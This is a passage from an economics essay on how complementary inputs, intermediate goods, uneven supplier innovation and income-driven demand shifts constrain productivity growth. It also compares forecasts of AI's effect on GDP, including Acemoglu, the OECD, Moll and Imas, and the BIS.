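Oil's share rose far more than the usual values of σ would suggest. If σ between oil and everything else had been 0.5, a 13% cut in supply would have raised oil's share only from 1.8% to about 2.1%. A rise to 7.6% requires a σ of around 0.08, assuming nothing else changed. In the short run, people could do little to replace the gasoline in their cars or the oil in their furnaces. A σ estimated from adjustments over decades can therefore badly understate the damage from a sudden shortage.

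The Baumol effect changes spending shares much more slowly. Baqaee and Farhi measure its size in the United States between 1948 and 2014. Weighting each industry's TFP growth by its actual share in each year gives total growth of 68%. If every industry had kept its 1948 share, the total would have been 87%. The shift toward industries with slower TFP growth therefore lowered total TFP growth by 19 percentage points over 66 years, or 0.2 to 0.3 points a year.

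This estimate does not show that products are complements. People may also have spent more on slowly improving services because they became richer or their tastes changed, and the calculation includes these effects. It also takes each industry's TFP growth as given, although industries might have innovated differently if spending had not shifted.

### How purchased inputs multiply productivity differences

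Income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Charles Jones (2011) explains part of this gap with two features of production networks: firms use one another's products, and those products are complements.

Intermediate goods, the products that firms buy from other firms and use up in production, make up about half of the value of total output. Suppose every firm becomes 1% more productive. Output rises by 1%, which provides 1% more intermediate goods. Because these are half of all inputs, output rises by another 0.5%, then by 0.25%, and so on. The total effect is

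1 / (1 − ½) = 2%

This feedback resembles the one from saving and investment, which multiplies the effect by another 1.5 if the capital share is one third. Together, the two feedbacks triple the effect on log income, so a country whose firms are twice as productive ends up 2³, or 8, times as rich. Explaining a 50-fold income gap would require firms in rich countries to be about 14 times as productive if capital were the only multiplier, but only 3.7 times with both.

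These figures assume a σ of 1. When intermediate goods and labor are complements (σ < 1), the multiplier shrinks as firms become more productive and grows as they become less productive. Leaving capital aside, doubling every firm's productivity multiplies GDP by 4 at σ = 1 but by only 3.3 at σ = 0.5. Halving it reduces GDP to 25% of its old level at σ = 1 and to 17% at σ = 0.5.

When inputs are complements, a single unproductive supplier can also reduce output a great deal. Suppose production needs ten equally important inputs, and a poor country is as productive as a rich one in nine of them but only a tenth as productive in the last, perhaps because its power grid is unreliable. The next table shows the poor country's income as a percentage of the rich country's.

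| | Without multipliers | With capital and intermediate goods |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 79% | 50% |
| σ = 0.5, workers move | 68% | 31% |
| σ = 0.5, workers stay | 53% | 15% |

In the worst case, the country loses 85% of its potential income because one input out of ten is bad. Kremer's O-ring theory gives a similar result for mistakes within a firm, but here the damage comes from a shortage and spreads through the market. Baqaee and Farhi recall that Jones also noted that the effective elasticity depends on whether markets allocate resources or someone assigns them. This explains the difference between the last two rows.

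The example leaves out trade. A country can avoid most of the loss by importing the input it makes badly, but many inputs, such as local transport and reliable courts, are hard to import.

### Uneven innovation among suppliers

In the models so far, a weak supplier makes its customers' inputs scarce but does not affect how fast the customers themselves improve. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, argue that a weak supplier also slows its customers' improvement. An industry's inventions often depend on advances by several suppliers at once. For example, while batteries remained heavy and expensive, electric cars were impractical even with better software and sensors, so carmakers had less reason to develop these cars.

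Fast progress in a few industries, such as electronics, may do less for the economy than the same average progress spread evenly. Suppose an industry starts with equal amounts of two inputs, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. If the supply of both grows by 2% a year, the combined input rises by 81% in 30 years. If one grows by 4% a year and the other doesn't grow, it rises by only 53%. This example shows the loss from scarce inputs, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues look for an additional effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which by definition excludes changes in the amount of inputs.

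*Bottlenecks* tests the idea by comparing industries whose suppliers advanced at similar rates with industries whose suppliers advanced at very different rates. For each industry, it measures the variance in TFP growth and in innovation across suppliers. The core data cover US manufacturing between 1977 and 2007. The paper reports that an industry's own TFP growth and innovation are lower when its suppliers' progress is more uneven.

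The variance of TFP growth across industries rose substantially after 1987. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if it had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007, close to its rate in the previous two decades. By this estimate, uneven innovation explains nearly all of the slowdown in their data.

There are reasons to doubt an effect of this size. A published comment on *Bottlenecks* objects that the paper cannot account for the main turning points in postwar TFP growth: a slowdown after the early 1970s, a speedup in the mid-1990s and another slowdown in the mid-2000s. It attributes the problem to the manufacturing dataset, since most of the decade that the paper treats as slow falls within the speedup seen in broader data. A common cause, such as import competition, could also have slowed an industry while affecting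 its suppliers unevenly.

The theory predicts that total productivity should take off rapidly if the lagging industries start to innovate faster. The researchers call this forecast "perhaps even rash" in a passage quoted in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. AI that sped up innovation in batteries, construction and medicine as well as software would be a good test of the theory.

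### What Hulten's theorem leaves out of AI forecasts

One of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth rests on Hulten's theorem. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, and gets about 0.1 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year over the next decade.

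The theorem can make such a forecast too high or too low, depending partly on how the forecaster measures the gain. If AI saves 40% of the time a task takes, a worker can do 67% more of it per hour. Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out in the appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI* that earlier papers, including Acemoglu's, counted such a saving as a gain of only 40%. The next table gives the rise in GDP when AI cuts the cost of a small or a large group of tasks by 40%.

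| Calculation | Tasks are 5% of GDP | Tasks are one third of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost share × cost saving | 2.0% | 13.3% |
| Hulten's theorem with a 67% productivity gain | 2.6% | 18.6% |
| σ = 0.3, workers move | 2.2% | 16.3% |
| σ = 0.3, workers stay | 1.5% | 12.0% |

Complementarity always pushes the gain below the figure in the second row. Acemoglu's method corresponds to the first row, which is too low if workers can move to other tasks and too high if they cannot. For a group of tasks as small as 5% of GDP, the error is at most half a percentage point over the whole period. The omitted terms therefore cannot turn Acemoglu's forecast into a large one, but a higher estimate of how much work AI will do could.

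Including intermediate goods raises the forecast only if AI saves on them. If AI reduces the labor and capital that every industry needs by 1%, for example by drafting contracts faster, GDP rises by about 1%. If it also reduces their use of steel, electricity and other purchased inputs by 1%, for example by helping factories make fewer defective parts, GDP rises by about 2%.

### AI in input–output models

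Several economists have put AI into models in which industries buy from one another. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) divides AI's effect on productivity into three parts: the direct gains in each industry, a further gain as these make other industries' inputs cheaper, and a loss from the Baumol effect. It estimates that the net effect over ten years would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth.

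In some of the OECD's scenarios, demand responds readily to prices, and workers and capital can change industries. In others, demand hardly responds, and workers and capital stay where they are. A simple calculation shows why the OECD pairs these two frictions. Suppose AI raises productivity by 20% in one half of the economy and by 2% in the other. Even if workers stay where they are, GDP rises by 10.6% at σ = 1 and by 10.3% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.1, it rises by 7.6% if workers stay and by about 10.3% if they can move. For gains of this size, the Baumol effect is therefore a serious drag only when substitution is very difficult and workers cannot move.

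Filippucci, Gal and Schief use a similar model to show that preventing workers from leaving a fast-improving industry for a slow one makes the Baumol effect worse. The effect is commonly misread because standard productivity statistics record such moves as a loss, which makes it seem that keeping workers in place would help growth. If they stayed, the fast industry could sell its extra output only at much lower prices. In the two-task example from the start, with σ at ½, making task 1 four times as productive raises output to 1.6 if workers stay and to 1.78 if some move to task 2. Task 1's share of spending falls to 20% in the first case and only to 33% in the second.

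How much AI raises a country's productivity depends heavily on which industries it has. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimate that AI can speed up 50% to 80% of tasks in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. They project 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have fewer knowledge-intensive services and adopt AI more slowly.

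These projections are several times Acemoglu's, although both assume a gain of roughly 30% on each affected task. Most of the difference probably comes from how many tasks AI affects. If AI speeds up half of all tasks and 60% of firms use it, the 30% gain comes to about 9% over ten years before any network effects. The projections are based on the abilities of 2023 language models and software built around them, so they are of little use for predicting the effects of the more capable AI agents of 2026.

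Models of single countries give a similar range, with one exception. *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) finds that in its baseline scenarios, AI adds less than 0.5 percentage points a year to Finland's growth over a decade. AI can add more than 1 point if firms automate more and the income shares of labor and information technology change. Hulten's theorem holds these shares constant, so it would miss part of this larger effect.

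The exception is a model of Australia by Lennox and Dixon (2026), with 45 industries and 97 occupations. Workers can do each task alone or with AI, or firms can automate it with equipment and AI services. Real GDP rises by 29.8% in the long run, but only about a third of this, or 10 percentage points, comes directly from higher productivity at the task level. That direct gain is close to what the OECD's models give for a decade of fairly rapid adoption. The total is much higher largely because it includes effects that follow the initial gain.

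A country can also benefit from AI through imports. *AI meets trade* (2026) uses a model of many countries and industries in which AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly still gain from cheaper imports made with it. But unless their own firms adopt it too, their industries lose competitiveness, especially those where AI can do much of the work. Imports cannot relieve every shortage, since a country with too few builders or nurses cannot buy their services from an AI-intensive economy abroad.

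## Spending that moves to labor-intensive goods as incomes rise

As people get richer, they may want more nursing, teaching and other work that is hard to automate, even if its price stays the same. The Baumol effect, which works through prices, leaves this out, and so do most growth models of AI. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle observes that nearly all such studies are about how AI could raise productivity, and few are about what people will want the extra productivity for.

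Demand is nonhomothetic when richer people divide their spending differently from poorer people who face the same prices. For example, richer people spend a smaller share of their budget on food. If they spend a larger share on hard-to-automate services, growth itself shifts spending toward the unautomated tasks that limit output.

### Separating the effects of prices and incomes

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, build a growth model around a demand function called nonhomothetic CES. For two goods it is

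Ω₁^(1/σ) · (X₁/C^ε₁)^((σ−1)/σ) + Ω₂^(1/σ) · (X₂/C^ε₂)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1

X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two goods that people consume, and the weights Ω₁ and Ω₂ measure how much people like each. C is an index of how well off people are. The elasticity σ now measures substitution between consumer goods instead of tasks. The new parameters ε₁ and ε₂ determine how demand for each good changes as C rises. If both equal 1, the formula reduces to an ordinary CES function with C as its output.

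The ratio of the two goods' shares of spending, s₂/s₁, is

s₂/s₁ = (Ω₂/Ω₁) × (p₂/p₁)^(1−σ) × C^((1−σ)(ε₂−ε₁))

where p₁ and p₂ are prices. The second factor is the price effect and the third is the income effect.

Suppose good 1 is machine-made and good 2 is a human service, with equal weights, σ = 0.5, ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 2. The two prices and C all start at 1.

| Change | Price factor | Income factor | Services' share of spending |
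|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Goods become four times cheaper, C stays at 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| C rises to 4, prices stay the same | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 80% |

C does not have to rise in proportion to spending. In the third row, people spend nine times as much to reach a C of 4, buying six times as many goods and twelve times as many services. Prices have not changed, so in a model with only the Baumol effect, the services share would have stayed at 50%.

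The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which people buy more of it when their total spending rises by 1% at fixed prices. In this demand function it is

income elasticity = σ + (1 − σ) × ε / (average ε, weighted by spending shares)

A good is a luxury if its elasticity is above 1 and a necessity if it is below 1. Luxuries have an above-average ε when σ is below 1 and a below-average ε when σ is above 1. The average changes with spending, so a luxury can later become a necessity. Comin and colleagues calculate from their estimates that manufactured goods were a luxury in Tanzania in 2000 but a necessity in the Netherlands.

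### How much income has changed the economy so far

Comin and colleagues estimate the parameters twice, once from a survey of US households between 1999 and 2010 and once from the postwar history of 39 countries. They use annual income to filter out temporary swings in household spending, and compare households in the same region. The country estimates use changes over time in employment, prices and consumption.

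| | US households | 39 countries |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| ε for agriculture, manufacturing, services | 0.20, 1, 1.65 | 0.02, 1, 1.17 |
| Income elasticity of agriculture | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Income elasticity of manufacturing | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Income elasticity of services | 1.20 | 1.14 |

The pattern holds for households above and below the median income. It also holds in India, where food and other farm products take 52% of the average budget in the data, compared with 12% in the United States. The Indian survey has no usable prices, so it gives only the relative sizes of the differences between the ε values, but these are almost the same as in the US. In older demand functions, income effects usually fade as people become rich, but the data show little sign of this.

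Income explains most of the structural change that the estimated model predicts within countries. It accounts for 98% of the predicted variation in agricultural employment relative to manufacturing, and prices account for 2%. For services relative to manufacturing, income alone accounts for 84% and prices alone for 27%. These shares overlap because income and prices both change as countries grow. Attributing all of the overlap to prices still leaves 73% for income.

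That 73% is a share of what the model predicts, and the model leaves much of what happened unexplained. Once each country's average employment share in each sector is removed, the model explains 29% of the remaining variation, compared with 13% and 14% for two older demand functions.

Boppart (2014), in *Structural Change and the Kaldor Facts in a Growth Model*, estimates that rising incomes and changes in relative prices each account for about half of the US shift in spending from goods to services. In US data, the share of spending on goods and the price of goods relative to services both decline at constant rates, and poor households spend a larger part of their budgets on goods than rich ones do. Boppart's model reproduces these facts together with steady growth of the whole economy.

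Comin and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to one feature of Boppart's demand function, in which demand for services responds less and less to prices as the economy grows. When they used Boppart's function to analyze artificial data from their own model, they attributed four times as much of the change to prices as they did with their own function. This test shows that Boppart's method would exaggerate the role of prices if nonhomothetic CES were correct, but it does not show whether nonhomothetic CES is correct.

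A larger problem in applying the estimates to automation is that machines can do some of the work counted as services. In the household data, services include rent, utilities and television subscriptions as well as health care. Machines already provide much of what a television subscriber pays for, and AI could take over a good deal of the work in other services. The estimates are therefore good evidence that richer people spend more on services, but only indirect evidence that they will spend more on human labor.

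### What the income effect does to growth

To see the effect on growth, suppose that labor is the only input, that workers can change jobs freely, and that output per worker rises by 4% a year in machine-made goods and by 1% in human services. Each sector starts with half of spending. Real consumption then grows at

growth = goods' share × 4% + services' share × 1%

which is 2.5% at the start. How the shares change depends on both effects:

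growth of (services' share / goods' share) = (1 − σ) × (productivity growth in goods − in services) + (income elasticity of services − of goods) × growth of real consumption

With σ = 0.5 and the ε values from the two-good example, the initial income elasticities are 1.17 for services and 0.83 for goods, close to the US estimates. At first, the price effect raises the ratio by 1.5% a year, and the income effect adds 0.8%. The next table shows how growth develops in this case and four others.

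| σ | Income effect | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | Services are luxuries | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 1.2 | None | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 1.2 | Services are luxuries | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | Goods are strong luxuries | 2.7% | 2.8% | 4% |

When σ is below 1, the income effect only makes the slowdown start sooner, unless services never improve, in which case it also lowers the cap on output. In the earlier two-task example where workers were free to move, output could at most quadruple. If task 2 is a service with the income elasticities used here, measured output can reach at most 3.3 times its starting level.

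The fourth row departs further from the earlier results, where scarce tasks could not hold back growth if σ was above 1. At σ = 1.2, spending shifts toward goods as they get cheaper, and this price effect lowers the ratio of services to goods by 0.6% a year. The income effect raises it by 0.8%, so the ratio still rises and growth eventually falls to 1%. This is a special case of a result in Comin and colleagues' paper. When labor is the only input, the sector that takes over in the long run is the one with the lowest ratio of productivity growth to ε if σ is below 1, and the highest if σ is above 1.

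The last row shows the reverse case, with initial income elasticities of 1.4 for goods and 0.6 for services. Machine-made goods take a growing share of spending even though they keep getting cheaper. With these growth rates and σ = 0.5, this happens only if the goods elasticity exceeds the services elasticity by more than 0.6. Services have been the luxuries so far, but the estimates cover products that already exist. AI could create new goods that people buy mainly once they are rich, such as household robots or personalized entertainment.

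Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that theory alone cannot settle whether new products would speed up measured growth, even when machines do all the work. Real consumption growth is the average growth rate of the quantities of different goods, weighted by spending. Even a very valuable new product therefore adds little to it if people spend a lot on the product but its quantity grows slowly. In another essay, Trammell concludes that general-purpose robots that build more robots could make prosperity explode without making GDP explode, or the reverse.

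### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10% a year would require five conditions, one of which is that people keep spending on automated products. The others are fast automation across the whole economy, both buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value, and explosive technological progress from automated research. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively and accept that textbook growth models allow double-digit growth, but they consider it extremely unlikely that all five conditions will hold within 10 to 15 years.

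Automation may not cover everything people buy, because some jobs are too messy to automate and some products need scarce physical inputs. Moll and Imas also name relational goods, which people value partly because another person provides them, as they might value a live concert or a conversation with a therapist. Even a machine that did the task very well might not give these customers what they want.

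Experiments by Imas and others offer some support for the idea of relational goods. According to JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for an identical good after learning that some others had been randomly barred from buying it. AI involvement greatly reduced this premium, because people saw AI-made goods as easy to reproduce. These results suggest that human-made goods can keep a high price, but they do not show that people would spend a growing share of their income on such goods, which is what would slow growth.

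If human services make up half of spending and grow by 1% a year, everything else has to grow by 19% a year for the economy to grow by 10%. If they make up 80% of spending, everything else has to grow by 46%. The next table starts from the first case and shows growth ten years later, using the same initial income elasticities of 1.17 and 0.83.

| σ | Price effect only | Price and income effects |
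|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| 1.2 | 11.6% | 10.1% |

At σ = 0.5, double-digit growth ends quickly, but mostly because of the price effect. At σ = 1.2, double-digit growth lasts the whole decade. Income may have been the main cause of structural change in the past, but rapid automation would change relative prices far more than past growth did. Over a decade, Moll and Imas's argument about spending therefore depends more on σ than on richer people's taste for human services, unless that taste is much stronger than in the historical estimates.

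Their baseline is growth of 4% to 5% a year, which they already consider massive because growth of 4.7% would double incomes in 15 years. Growth of 16.6% would increase them tenfold in that time. They consider the baseline reasonable, but say that it carries enormous uncertainty and is not a forecast. They also note that Korinek and colleagues' model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. However, that scenario relies on assumed gains from better AI and hardly at all on faster general research, which suggests that the fifth condition is too strict for a short burst of growth.

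In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes rebounds from recessions. At these odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

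The bet's threshold is much higher than the essay's. If growth ran at 12% for several years, Moll would win the bet even though the essay's main claim was wrong. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario falls almost exactly at the bet's threshold, because GDP growth of 15.4% with population growth of 0.33% raises GDP per person by 15.0%.

### Investment as a reply, and its limits

The most promising reply is that companies, as well as consumers, buy things such as chips, data centers and robots, and this investment counts toward GDP. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, which is not a response to Moll and Imas, attributes explosive growth to AI workers being easier to add than human ones. In the simulations of *GATE*, growth becomes very fast even before AI has automated most tasks. Because *GATE* has a single final product, it cannot address the objection that people might want human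 services, but it does show that output could go to investment instead.

Suppose consumption makes up 80% of GDP and grows by 3% a year because people spend heavily on human services, while investment makes up 20% and grows by 30%. GDP then grows by 8.4%. If the investment share rises to 40%, GDP growth reaches 13.8% with no change in what consumers want. Similarly, in Comin and colleagues' model, the capital stock grows in the long run at a rate that depends on productivity in making investment goods, whatever happens to consumer spending. An economy where people mostly buy one another's services could therefore grow at double-digit rates for a time, but consumption would grow much more slowly.

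In the Bank for International Settlements paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that such an economy could undermine its own progress, because automation raises the share of output that goes to investment and leaves a smaller consumer market to reward the next AI innovation.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes how weak consumer demand could stall automation. Workers spend most of their income on goods and services. As machines replace them, more of the economy's income goes to further investment in AI, so capacity expands while the consumer base may shrink. Firms that expect this may decide that automating the next task would be unprofitable. If they do, productivity stalls even though the technology could automate more. BIS economists also simulated a task-based growth model with two types of households that differ in how much of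 any extra income they spend, and found that AI's long-run effects depend on the scenario.

This argument resembles an older one by the writer Martin Ford, which Imas discusses in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. Ford predicted that a mass-market economy must eventually decline under full automation because workers are also the customers. The BIS mechanism is milder because it weakens as soon as it takes effect. If firms stop automating, income also stops moving from workers to investment.

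The consumer market can grow even as consumption's share of output falls. If output rises from 100 to 150 while the consumption share falls from 80% to 60%, consumer spending still rises from 80 to 90. It falls only if the share drops below about 53%. But innovation can become less profitable even when the market grows. If the cost of automating the next task rises in line with output, it rises by 50% in this example, while the market grows by only 12.5%. The argument therefore depends as much on how innovation costs change as on how much people consume.

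There is still little evidence for the mechanism. The BIS finds that countries better prepared for AI generally have a lower ratio of consumption to GDP. This is equally consistent with a boom in data-center construction and a loss of income among workers, but only the loss of income would create the bottleneck.

The owners of AI companies could also restore the consumer market by spending more of their profits. Spending on automated products would encourage further automation, while spending on human services would raise wages but give firms little new reason to automate.
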